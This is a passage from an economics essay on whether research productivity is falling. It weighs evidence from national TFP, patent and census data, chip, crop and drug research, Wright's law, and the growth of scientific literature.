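Research productivity also falls when progress is measured in absolute amounts rather than percentages. If TFP rose by a constant amount each year while research effort rose 23-fold, each unit of effort now adds about one twenty-third as much as in the 1930s, compared with one forty-first when progress is measured in percentages. For computer chips, however, the same change of scale turned a steep decline in research productivity into a huge increase. Philippon acknowledges that additive growth does not necessarily solve the puzzle, because his equation does not explain why a growing number of researchers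 hasn't produced larger gains.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the two models more formally. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not Charles Jones.) They gave each model a starting probability and raised or lowered it each year according to how well the model had predicted TFP ten years ahead. The American data up to 1960 were not enough to decide between the models. By 2022, the probability of the additive model was close to 1, even when they had started by strongly favouring the exponential one. Abroad, they found that the additive model did better in most of the 23 countries, whereas the earlier paper had reported that it did better in all of them.

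The test compares only two models. Jones and colleagues concede that they could not reject a model in which TFP curves upwards more gently than an exponential. For example, a model in which TFP grows with the square of time lies between the two and might fit just as well.

They also suggest that their results put Jones's exponent φ near zero, which means β is near 1. This would follow if research effort had been constant. If effort has grown at the average rate that Bloom and colleagues report, constant gains since 1947 require a β of about 4. Jones and colleagues could reply that official R&D figures capture only a fraction of the work that goes into innovation, which is why they prefer to study TFP directly. But the path of TFP alone can't show how hard the gains were to achieve.

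### Counting ideas separately from growth

Research raises productivity in two steps. Researchers have ideas, and then businesses put them to use. Dividing growth by research effort measures both steps together, so a change in either one affects β. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that needs more and more fuel to keep accelerating. The engine may be reaching its limits, the car may be going uphill, or the road may have become rougher.

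A numerical example shows how large the effect of the second step could be. Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and each researcher continues to have the same number of ideas a year. The stock of ideas will eventually grow by 4 per cent a year too. If each 1 per cent increase in ideas raises productivity by only 0.4 per cent, productivity will grow by 1.6 per cent a year. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, will then fall by about 4 per cent a year, although each researcher still finds as many ideas as before.

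In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two steps separately, using patent counts to measure ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records from 1977 to 2021, which cover almost all private non-farm American firms with employees. In their data, R&D spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same divergence that earlier studies had found.

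Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D nevertheless rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. This is a cautious estimate because wages rose faster than prices, so each inflation-adjusted dollar paid for less of a researcher's time. Among publicly listed companies, patents per dollar ended slightly below their initial level. Listed companies' share of patents also fell from 63 to 55 per cent, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70 to 30 per cent. These declines weaken the evidence from listed companies above, because that evidence leaves out a growing share of the firms that produce new ideas.

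But the rise in patents per dollar also comes from only some firms, because Fort and colleagues could calculate the ratio only for those in the government's R&D surveys. Those firms held 65 per cent of patents in the 1970s and 59 per cent by the 2010s. To include the others, they used payroll as a substitute for research spending, first in R&D laboratories, then in all professional and management offices, and finally in the whole firm.

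With these measures, they estimated how many more patents a firm gets when it increases its own research. In the late 1970s, a 10 per cent increase in R&D spending was associated with 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6 per cent more. Estimates using the payroll measures were flat or rising in nearly every case. These correlations may not show the effect of research itself, since a firm with a promising new product may both spend more on research and file more patents. The estimates also show steep diminishing returns at any one time. Even in the 2010s, a firm that doubled its R&D could expect only about 40 per cent more patents.

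Fort and colleagues then asked whether firms with unchanged research would have received fewer patents over time. They found a clear, lasting decline in only two of 18 versions of this test. But one of those two used the most familiar measure of research productivity, which compares ordinary patents with R&D spending. In that version, patents grew much more slowly than expected from the increase in R&D spending. The same calculation produced both this decline and the rising response to R&D. The two trends partly offset each other, so neither gives the full picture alone.

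More patents per dollar can be consistent with what Bloom and colleagues found. In Jones's equation with a β between 0 and 1, each researcher finds more and more ideas, but research productivity in percentage terms falls.

For patents, research productivity in percentage terms is the growth rate of the patent stock divided by research effort. R&D roughly tripled, so the growth rate would also have had to roughly triple for this measure to stay constant. Fort and colleagues report that the growth rate rose, with large swings, but they do not claim it tripled. Their results are hard to reconcile with a β of 3 if patents are a good measure of ideas, but they do not rule out a β between 0 and 1.

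### From patents to growth

For the second step, Fort and colleagues compared each firm's growth with the growth of its patent stock over five-year periods. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points more at firms whose patent stock grew by an extra 10 points. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. If anything, the link between patents and growth has become stronger.

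They also estimated how much of patenting firms' total sales growth was associated with new patents and how much with hiring. The remainder includes anything that affected all firms at once, plus small effects of firms' size and age. The table gives the results in percentage points for each five-year period.

| Period | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
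| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents were associated with between 1 and 4 percentage points of growth in every period, and with about 27 per cent of total growth over the forty years. The decline was in growth not associated with patents, which was positive from 1982 to 2007 and slightly negative afterwards. Fort and colleagues conclude that ideas continued to contribute to growth while other forces held it back.

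The apparent size of this decline depends on the starting point. The part of growth that patents did not account for was lowest in 1977–82, and the peak that followed is partly an artefact of the census adding finance in 1992. Measured with sales per worker instead of total sales, this part of growth rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to roughly its late-1970s level.

The contribution from patents in the table did not grow, even though R&D tripled and patents per dollar increased. Fort and colleagues explain that more research leads to more new patents but does not necessarily raise the percentage growth rate of the patent stock. The same distinction separates their measure of research productivity from the one Bloom and colleagues use.

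### What a patent is worth

The argument that ideas are as easy to find as before works only if a patent today represents about as large an idea as one did in 1977. Firms keep some inventions secret, file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors, and respond to changes in patent law. A rising number of patents could therefore mean that firms are spreading the same knowledge across more patents.

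To check this, Fort and colleagues counted how often other firms' later patents cited each patent. They also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs had to score in the top 5 per cent of all US patents since 1836 on this measure. Citations per R&D dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per R&D dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then dropped sharply, but still ended above their late-1970s level.

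These measures reflect a patent's influence on other patents, which is closer to what we want than a simple count of patents but still isn't an effect on output. The surge in breakthroughs also resembles one of Kurzweil's S-curves, in which a new field supplies a fresh stock of ideas. Fort and colleagues themselves note that the levelling-off within maturing fields agrees with Bloom and colleagues' results for single technologies.

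Their main defence is the link between patents and growth, which should have weakened if patents had become less valuable. This is reasonable evidence about a patent's value to its owner, but its value to the economy may differ. A firm can use a patent to take customers from a rival, which raises its own sales but may not raise total output. If patents became better at keeping competitors out, the link between a firm's patents and its growth would strengthen even if the ideas were no better.

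Firms other than the one that patents an idea also get much of its benefit. These estimates include that benefit in the remainder, because it affects many firms at once. So if new ideas had become less useful to everyone except their owners, the remainder would decline, as Fort and colleagues found. They recognise this possibility and suggest that large firms may have become better at keeping others from using their ideas. A fall in the usefulness of the ideas themselves would look the same in their data.

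According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, an earlier draft of the study also found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen over time, judged by how a company's share price moved when it received one. The essay interprets this as a sign that firms produce better technology than before but receive a smaller reward for it. But the average value would also fall if patents covered smaller ideas than before.

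### Competition and market turnover

The essay in Asterisk argues that markets have become worse at turning ideas into growth. An economy's productivity depends on how productive each firm is and on how workers are divided among firms. If one firm produces 100 units per worker, another produces 200, and each employs half the workers, the average is 150. If the more productive firm expands to three-quarters of the workforce, the average rises to 175 without any new ideas. When more productive firms stop gaining workers from less productive ones, this source of growth disappears.

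According to the essay, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2017) found in US census data that the average firm's productivity kept growing as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates (2020) compared several possible causes of the decline in turnover among American firms, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a business. They attributed almost all of the decline to lagging firms catching up more slowly with the leaders in their industry.

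These descriptions refer to slightly different problems, though Asterisk treats them as one. In the first, customers fail to move to more productive firms, while in the second, less productive firms fail to learn what the leaders know. Akcigit and Ates call the second problem a decline in the spread of knowledge, a label the essay rejects because laggards can fail to catch up for other reasons. If they fail because the leaders' technology has become harder to understand and copy, part of the market explanation is a form of rising difficulty.

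International comparisons give the market explanation some support. Philippon found that after 1990, yearly gains in TFP fell by more than half in the euro area and Japan, rose slightly in the United States and Sweden, and stayed the same in Denmark. Some slowdown was expected as countries finished catching up with the United States, but gains in the euro area and Japan fell well below American ones. These countries can all draw on much the same ideas, so a worldwide shortage of ideas can't explain why only some of them slowed.

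However, weaker competition would mainly explain why growth has slowed in recent decades, and slower growth accounts for only a factor of 1.8 in the 41-fold fall. The rest comes from a 23-fold rise in effort that failed to raise growth. To explain that failure too, markets would have had to waste a growing share of new ideas for about seventy years, including decades of strong growth. The evidence on market turnover falls well short of showing this.

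The answer matters for predictions about AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if low output per researcher is the main constraint, a large supply of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If the constraint lies in how firms adopt ideas and compete, more researchers would help much less. (The think tank employs Nathan Goldschlag, one of the authors of the patent study on which its argument relies.)

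### The ability of additional researchers

Average research productivity can also fall when a growing share of workers go into research instead of production, because workers differ in ability, as Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show according to Fort and colleagues' summary. Suppose a country's best 100 researchers have one idea each per year and the next 100 have half an idea each. If the country employs the first group and then adds the second, effort doubles but ideas rise by only 50 per cent, so the average falls by a quarter even though problems have not become harder.

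Ekerdt and Wu find that such declines are temporary. Once the share of workers in research stops rising, growth in the workforce no longer lowers researchers' average ability, because the mix of abilities stays the same. A decline caused by harder problems would continue as long as technology improved.

Bloom and colleagues believe they have already allowed for this. Less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to R&D spending and therefore less to measured effort. This correction works if researchers' pay reflects their ability to do research. But a good production engineer who moves to a laboratory will usually want at least their old salary, even if their research is mediocre. In that case, spending rises by more than research ability does, and the correction is incomplete.

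Differences in ability are unlikely to explain the whole decline, though. If problems had become no harder and markets no worse, the fact that growth did not rise at all would mean that the researchers the country added after the 1930s contributed nothing. More plausibly, falling average ability explains part of the decline and makes the estimate of β somewhat too high.

The national and company records show that growth per unit of research effort has fallen a great deal, even when we measure growth in amounts instead of percentages, but they do not show why. If the supply of ideas is the cause, stronger competition would raise growth only temporarily, if at all, and research effort would have to keep rising to maintain percentage growth. If markets are the cause, stronger competition could raise growth without more research. If falling average ability among researchers is the cause, the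 decline would end when the share of people in research stopped rising. These predictions are hard to test on a whole economy because research effort, competition and the mix of researchers have all changed over the same decades, and TFP and patents are imperfect measures of what the researchers achieved.

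## Evidence from single technologies

Single technologies offer a cleaner test than whole economies because economists can measure their progress in physical units. A bushel of corn has barely changed in fifty years, while the goods that make up national output keep changing. National productivity can also rise because workers move to better firms, which doesn't affect the number of transistors on a chip. And few enough organisations work on any one technology that economists can add up their research spending.

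### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues looked for technologies with long records of both progress and research. For computer chips, they used the number of transistors per chip and the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. For four American crops, they used harvest per acre and public and private research spending. For new drugs, they used the number the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year and the drug industry's research spending. As in their national calculation, they divided spending by wages.

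"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the number of scientific publications to measure research effort on each disease, because it lacked spending figures for individual diseases. It measures progress in years of life saved, multiplying the share of deaths the disease causes by the years of life lost per death and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. For example, if cancer causes a quarter of deaths, each person who dies of it loses ten years of life, and its death rate falls by 2 per cent, the saving is 0.05 years per person, or 50 years per 1,000 people.

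The table compares the end of each period with the beginning. Yearly progress is a growth rate for chips and crops, and an absolute number for drugs and diseases. Where there are two figures, the first is based on a narrow count of research (only seed breeding for crops, only clinical trials for diseases) and the second on a broad one (including crop protection for crops, all publications for diseases).

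| Technology | Yearly progress at the end (start = 1) | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 1 (assumed) | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 0.4 | 23- or 5-fold | fell 52- or 12-fold | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 1.3 | 23- or 7-fold | fell 19- or 6-fold | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 0.5 | 6- or 2-fold | fell 12- or 4-fold | 6.8 or 3.7 |
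| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 2.8 | 11- or 1.7-fold | fell 4-fold or rose 1.7-fold | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 1.8 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold | – |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 2.9 | 14- or 3.5-fold | fell 4.8- or 1.2-fold | – |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 0.7 | 16- or 6-fold | fell 23- or 8-fold | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 1.0 | 24- or 5-fold | fell 25- or 5-fold | – |

β varies widely between technologies. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 per cent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but chip density grew by 35 per cent a year, so β is only 0.2. Corn yields grew by about 1.4 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 6 to 10 per cent, so β is between 4.5 and 7.2. For the economy as a whole, β is a little over 3.

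If λ = 1, the return to research, r, is 1/β, which is 5 for chips, about 0.3 for the economy and between 0.14 and 0.22 for corn. Doubling all the research ever done would then multiply chip density by 32, but raise total factor productivity by about a quarter and corn yields by 10 to 17 per cent. A technology that did its own research would improve faster and faster if r were above 1, as it is for chips but not for corn. Past technologies therefore support different predictions about self-improving machines, depending on which one is used as the example.

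These values also depend on the units. If engineers make transistors half as wide, four times as many fit on a chip. Someone who measured progress by width instead of number would see growth of about 17 per cent a year and get a β of 0.4 from the same history. Doublings of chip density can't be converted into doublings of corn yield, so β shows how much research a doubling takes, but not how valuable it is.

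For the main crops, even fixed-size increases in yield have become harder to achieve, as a β above 1 implies. Corn yields rose by only about three-quarters over the forty years, so measuring gains in bushels rather than percentages makes little difference. Bushels added per unit of research still fell about 30-fold on the narrow count of research and 7-fold on the broad one.

Harvests are an imperfect measure of what crop researchers achieve, because some of their work only prevents losses as pests adapt, and some lowers farmers' costs without raising yields. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this evidence in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, notes that corn yields in Iowa more than doubled because farmers now grow more than twice as many plants per acre. Each plant produced about as much grain in 2020 as in 1963. According to the review, the share of research aimed at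 yields has probably fallen, but it would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 per cent for research on corn yields to be as productive as before. The review also describes long periods when research effort on cotton and wheat hardly changed and yields kept growing steadily.

Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life expectancy, because life expectancy grows by roughly constant amounts. They give no β for medicine because β compares percentages. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and the highest female life expectancy in any country has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

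Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then much less so. In the mid-1980s, breast cancer research saved about 16 years of life per 100,000 people for each published trial, but by 2006 it saved less than one. Publication counts may exaggerate the rise in effort, because they go up when universities give more credit for publishing. For all cancers together, the measured decline in productivity is nearly fivefold when effort is counted in trials and almost nothing when it is counted in publications.

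### How robust is the chip figure?

The estimate for chips depends on which research it includes. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, research effort rose 8-fold instead of 18-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold rise. Intel's own research rose 347-fold, but this is a poor guide to the industry as a whole, because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

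Nintil counted research effort again using only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment, to separate the work of fitting more transistors onto a chip from the work of designing what they do. These companies' spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015 while wages roughly doubled, so effective research rose about 8-fold. If density doubled ten times over those twenty years, β is about 0.3. All these counts put β between about 0.1 and 0.4, so the conclusion that chips have a high return to research does not depend on the choice of firms.

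Nintil's comparison of Intel with its rival AMD suggests that part of the decline may be due to individual companies. AMD's research budget hardly changed, yet the speed of its processors on one benchmark rose sixfold from 2016 to 2020, while Intel's rose by half. But AMD had more catching up to do, and its chips were made by TSMC, whose research does not appear in AMD's budget.

In 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues made a harsher criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They show that a few assumptions can make the increase in chip research disappear. They start from the 8-fold rise and suppose that half of semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. Next, they suppose that the best engineers have moved to software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas, which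 leaves no rise. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make research twice as hard as it needs to be, which would mean that chip ideas have become twice as easy to find.

The first of these adjustments is reasonable, and Bloom and colleagues made it themselves. The second is a guess about a quantity that someone could measure. The third relies on studies of mathematically gifted teenagers, in which the most gifted were about six times as likely to later obtain a patent as those slightly below them. Guzey and colleagues themselves call the combined result, that the number of researchers needed stayed constant, implausible. Their exercise does show that the 18-fold figure has a wide margin of error. If the true rise was only fourfold, β falls to about 0.1, and the return to research in chips is even higher than Bloom and colleagues estimated.

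Steve Wozniak's salary is a stronger argument against the claim that wages correct for differences in ability. In 1976, Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only 22 per cent more than the average male graduate. He could reportedly design computers that used half as many chips as those on the market, so his salary hardly reflected his ability.

### What counts as an idea

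Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues define an idea differently from case to case. In the chip and crop studies, a constant flow of ideas produces a constant percentage gain, while in the medical studies it adds a constant number of years of life. Life expectancy grew in a roughly straight line, but so did crop yields, so the same reasoning would require measuring crop gains in bushels rather than percentages. When Guzey and colleagues measured medical progress as percentage growth in life expectancy, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9. When they assumed that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, because the risk of death rises steeply with age, productivity rose by a factor of 1.2.

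Guzey and colleagues are right about the inconsistency, which extends DeLong's objection about scale to the other cases, but it matters a great deal for chips and little for corn. They overstate the problem when they claim that the method makes the results depend only on the number of researchers, whatever the pace of progress. This is true for chips, because Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth, but in the crop studies the measured pace changed. Growth in corn and wheat yields roughly halved, and growth in cotton yields nearly tripled.

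Bloom and colleagues replied to the essay before it was published. They wrote that linear progress from exponentially rising research only reinforces their claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They also asked whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. Their reply defends the claim about exponential growth, but not the broader statement that ideas are harder to find, which appears in their paper's title and their articles for general readers.

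What's New Under the Sun argues that laboratories spend part of their budgets on equipment, which gets better and cheaper as the economy grows. Economists count "effective researchers" by dividing research budgets by wages, so an effective researcher in 2014 comes with far better computers and instruments than one in 1971. The 18-fold rise in chip research was therefore needed even after better tools had offset part of the added difficulty.

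### Eroom's law

Drug research is the most extreme example of better tools failing to keep up with harder problems. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, falling roughly a hundredfold in total. In 2012, Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and his co-authors named this trend "Eroom's law", Moore's law spelt backwards. Over the same six decades, some of the industry's research tools improved about as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing improved faster.

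Bloom and colleagues measured an 11-fold fall in research productivity between 1970 and 2007, smaller than the roughly 17-fold fall that halving every nine years would produce. Their figure is lower partly because they divided spending by wages, which rose faster than prices.

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, proposed four main causes of the decline. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* highlights the one they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug for high blood pressure is like a new song that has to be better than the Beatles, when all the Beatles' records are free and nobody tires of them. Doctors can already prescribe cheap and effective older drugs. This is like Kortum's random search, in which a new technique counts only if it beats the best so far. The problem should matter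 less for diseases without good treatments, but those diseases often lack treatments because they are hard to treat.

The second cause is the "cautious regulator". After each drug disaster, regulators demand more evidence of safety and effectiveness, and they seldom relax the rules later. The third is a tendency to "throw money at it". Companies hired more people and started more projects, expecting results to rise in proportion.

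The fourth is excessive faith in basic research and brute force. Companies moved from testing substances in animals and patients to screening millions of molecules against a single protein they thought important in a disease. Screening became very cheap, but a molecule that acts on the protein may not help the patient.

A calculation shows why cheap screening may help so little. Suppose that a company spends $30 million to find each candidate drug and $70 million to test it in patients, and that one candidate in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1 billion. If finding candidates becomes a hundred times cheaper, the cost per approved drug falls only to about $700 million. If the cheaper method also picks worse candidates, so that one in fifteen succeeds, the cost rises to about $1.05 billion. But if a better understanding of the disease raises the success rate to one in five, the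 cost falls to $500 million even with the old screening.

Only some of these causes mean that the scientific problems became harder. The growing stock of good drugs raises the standard for new ones, so progress itself creates the difficulty. Stricter rules raise the cost of every drug without changing the biology, and the other two causes are mistakes that companies could correct. Scannell and colleagues therefore suggested that companies appoint a "dead drug officer" to explain why their drug candidates fail.

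*Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, reported that the number of new drugs per research dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then began to rise. Bloom and colleagues' figures had already shown a partial recovery after 2007. Possible reasons for the rise include better understanding of diseases, more careful choice of proteins to target, and greater willingness to abandon weak candidates early.

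Later approvals do not suggest a return to the old decline. The FDA approved many new drugs in 2020 and 2021, only 37 in 2022, and then 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. If approvals per dollar had kept halving every nine years, spending would have had to double every nine years just to keep approvals constant. But research spending has also grown, so high approval counts alone don't show rising productivity. About half of recent approvals are for rare-disease drugs, which often require smaller trials and help fewer patients, so medical benefit may have recovered less than the number of drugs.

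### Cost and experience

For many technologies, nobody has good records of research, but companies do know how much they have produced and what it cost. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Engineers have since found similar patterns for many products, including solar panels. Wright's law states that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

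c = c₁X^(−w),

where X is the number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly cost falls with experience. If each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent, 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is about 0.32.

Suppose a factory has so far produced one year's worth of output. If production stays constant, successive doublings of cumulative output take one, two, four and eight years, and so on. Ten doublings would cut cost by about 89 per cent, but they would take over a thousand years. If cumulative output instead grows at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year, ten doublings take 23 years and cost falls by roughly 10 per cent every year. In general, when X grows exponentially at rate g, cost falls exponentially at rate wg. Diminishing returns to experience therefore look like steady exponential progress over time, as long as production grows exponentially.

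Wright's law has the same form as Jones's equation. If A is the inverse of cost, A is proportional to X^w. Current production then takes the place of research effort, and β = 1/w. If cost falls 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles, β is about 3.1, close to the estimate for the whole economy. Solar panels have roughly followed this curve, and their cost fell quickly because cumulative production doubled many times. At this rate, twenty doublings cut cost to about 1 per cent of its original level.

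Falling costs can themselves raise production, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose that each 1 per cent fall in cost raises sales by ε per cent. Cumulative production then grows as

dX/dt = kX^(wε),

so wε is the growth exponent for the loop. With w = 0.32, growth is exponential only if a 1 per cent fall in cost raises sales by about 3.1 per cent, and demand for most goods responds much less than that. For such goods, the loop speeds up progress, but exponential improvement also requires demand to grow for other reasons, such as rising incomes or subsidies.

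It is hard to show that experience causes the fall in cost. If a technology gets cheaper at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to experience, and production also grows at a steady rate, a graph of cost against cumulative production still follows Wright's law. In 2013, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested how well several formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law did slightly better than a constant exponential decline over time, but the two were hard to tell apart because production had usually grown exponentially.

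The Second World War allowed a better test, because governments ordered weapons to meet military need, not because the weapons had become cheaper. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer found that growing experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of American military products. If this holds more widely, Wright's law overstates how much a company can reduce costs by producing more.

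### Parts that depend on one another

Wright's law doesn't explain why experience brings diminishing returns. James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sidney Redner and Jessika Trancik proposed an explanation in *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011). Their model is the most explicit account of how obstacles in a technology affect one another.

In the model, a product has many parts, each with its own cost. Engineers pick a part at random and redesign it, along with any parts that depend on it. A car maker that fits a larger engine, for example, may have to change the gearbox and the cooling system. Each redesigned part gets a new random cost. The engineers keep the change only if the total cost falls, and otherwise return to the old design.

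In the simplest case, a new design for a part is equally likely to cost any amount between zero and some maximum. If the part depends on no others, the chance that a new design is cheaper is proportional to the part's present cost, so halving the cost halves the chance of another improvement. If three parts must change together, the chance that their new total cost is lower is proportional to the cube of their present total (once that total is below the maximum cost of a single part). Halving the total then reduces the chance of another improvement to an eighth. Most attempts fail because a large saving on one part comes with a costly design for another.

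Each success also reduces cost by a constant fraction on average. If d parts must change together, the cost therefore falls at a rate proportional to

c^d × c = c^(d+1),

and after many trials the cost is proportional to the number of trials to the power −1/d. The table shows what this means.

| Parts that must change together, d | Chance of success after cost halves | Cost reduction from ten times the trials | Cost reduction from each doubling of trials |
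|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one-half | 10-fold | 50 per cent |
| 2 | one-quarter | 3.16-fold | 29 per cent |
| 3 | one-eighth | 2.15-fold | 21 per cent |
| 10 | about one-thousandth | 1.26-fold | 7 per cent |

If the number of trials is proportional to production, this is Wright's law with w = 1/d. With three interlocking parts, cost falls by almost exactly the 20 per cent per doubling of production that Wright observed. In Jones's equation, with trials as the measure of effort, β equals d. The model therefore produces the fishing-out effect even though good designs for each part remain as common as ever, because engineers have to find several of them at once.

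In real products, some parts have more connections than others. McNerney and colleagues found that the long-run pace of improvement then depends on the part that is hardest to improve. To identify it, they look for the redesign that would change each part while affecting the fewest others. The bottleneck is the part whose redesign affects the most parts. Its cost falls slowest, so it eventually makes up most of the total cost. A product with many simple parts and one group of highly interconnected parts improves quickly at first and slowly later.

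This mechanism also suggests that engineers can make a technology easier to improve by agreeing on standard connections between parts, so that they can redesign each part separately. In the model, running ten times as many trials brings a 2.15-fold benefit when parts interlock in groups of three and a 10-fold benefit when they are independent. The difficulty of improving a technology therefore depends partly on how people have chosen to build it.

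However, the engineers in the model learn nothing from their failures. Real engineers use theory and earlier tests to rule out most bad designs. They also get better tools, and the model doesn't account for how fast the cost of a trial falls. If simulations let engineers run a hundred times as many trials for the same money, the technology's cost can fall quickly even if its design is entangled.

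Computer chips show how much this omission matters. In the simplest version of the model, β can't be lower than 1, but the estimates for chips are between about 0.1 and 0.4. Chip makers had an unusual advantage because shrinking transistors let them fit more on a chip and, for decades, also made each one faster. They also designed new chips on computers that contained the previous ones. A technology with interlocking parts can therefore improve rapidly if one change improves many parts at once and the product is used to design its successors.

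### Technologies that replace others

The case studies might give a biased picture, because Bloom and colleagues needed technologies whose progress had been measured the same way for decades. This favours mature technologies that nothing has replaced. A study that begins when a field is well established misses the years when progress was easiest. In cancer research, productivity rose for about a decade before it fell, which shows how much the starting date can matter.

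A less selective comparison gives more mixed results. According to What's New Under the Sun, Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) found that research productivity rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries between 1996 and 2015 and fell in others. The overall decline was too small to distinguish from chance. But in manufacturing as a whole, research productivity fell in all five countries they examined.

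A more fundamental problem is that studies of a single technology can miss its replacement by another. Guzey and colleagues point out that someone who studied computing a century or two ago would have measured improvements in mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes. They could have found steeply declining research productivity without noticing that transistors were about to make these devices obsolete. Bloom himself has said that individual fields obviously slow down, and that what matters is whether enough new ones appear.

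A fixed team can achieve exponential progress by switching to new methods, even if each method gets much harder to improve. Suppose that β = 3 and the team takes seven years to double the performance of a technology. If it keeps the same method, the second doubling takes 56 years and the third takes 448. If it instead switches after each doubling to a new method that starts at the performance the old one had reached, but is as easy to improve as the old one was at first, every doubling takes seven years.

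This result assumes that the new method takes no research to find and works as well as the old one from the start. But people often work on a new method for decades before it can compete, and records of the old technology list that research under another heading or leave it out. If each new method takes twice as much research to find as the one before, the doublings slow down again. Bloom and colleagues compare ideas to oil in their summary for VoxEU. Drilling companies avoided the predicted shortage by finding new deposits in deep water and shale, but the new oil was more expensive to extract.

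When a technology is defined by what it does rather than how it works, measurements of its progress include some replacements of one method by another. Chip makers changed their materials, transistor designs and printing methods several times while the transistor count continued to rise, so the low β for chips includes the benefits of those changes. The crop studies, by contrast, follow a single kind of plant. This may explain part of the difference in β, but not all of it, since the economy as a whole includes every replacement and still has a β of about 3.

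Bloom and colleagues rely on that national figure to answer the objection about new technologies. Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity is a poor measure of invention. It fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold and crop yields rose by 16 per cent. Progress within a single technology can be measured well, but studying technologies one at a time leaves out much of the replacement of old ones by new ones. The national accounts include that replacement but measure invention badly. Historians can follow the price of light from candles to electric lamps, for example, but nobody can count all the research that led from one to the other.

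## Evidence from papers, citations and researchers' careers

A record of science as a whole includes every replacement of one method by another, which studies of single technologies leave out. Scientists have also left long records in papers, citations and prizes. If the effort behind science grows by 4 per cent a year while knowledge grows by a constant amount, each year's addition takes 4 per cent more effort than the last, as the strong version of the difficulty claim predicts. Effort is fairly easy to count, but there is no agreed unit for knowledge.

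### The growth of papers and scientists

The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the numbers of papers and scientists had grown exponentially for about three centuries, doubling every 10 to 15 years. If a profession doubles every 15 years and careers last 45, seven-eighths of the people who ever joined it are still working. Price expected growth to slow because the number of scientists could not exceed the population.

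Growth has slowed a little. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) estimated that the scientific literature has grown by 4.1 per cent a year over the long run, doubling every 17 years. UNESCO counted the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, nearly 14 per cent more than in 2014. At that rate, their number doubles in about 22 years.

Price guessed that the number of good scientists rises with the square root of the total number of scientists, so a profession four times as large has twice as many good ones. If the total grows exponentially, the number of good scientists also grows exponentially, at half the rate. Price did not conclude that knowledge grows linearly, which would require returns to diminish much more steeply.

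### Concepts, prizes and discoveries

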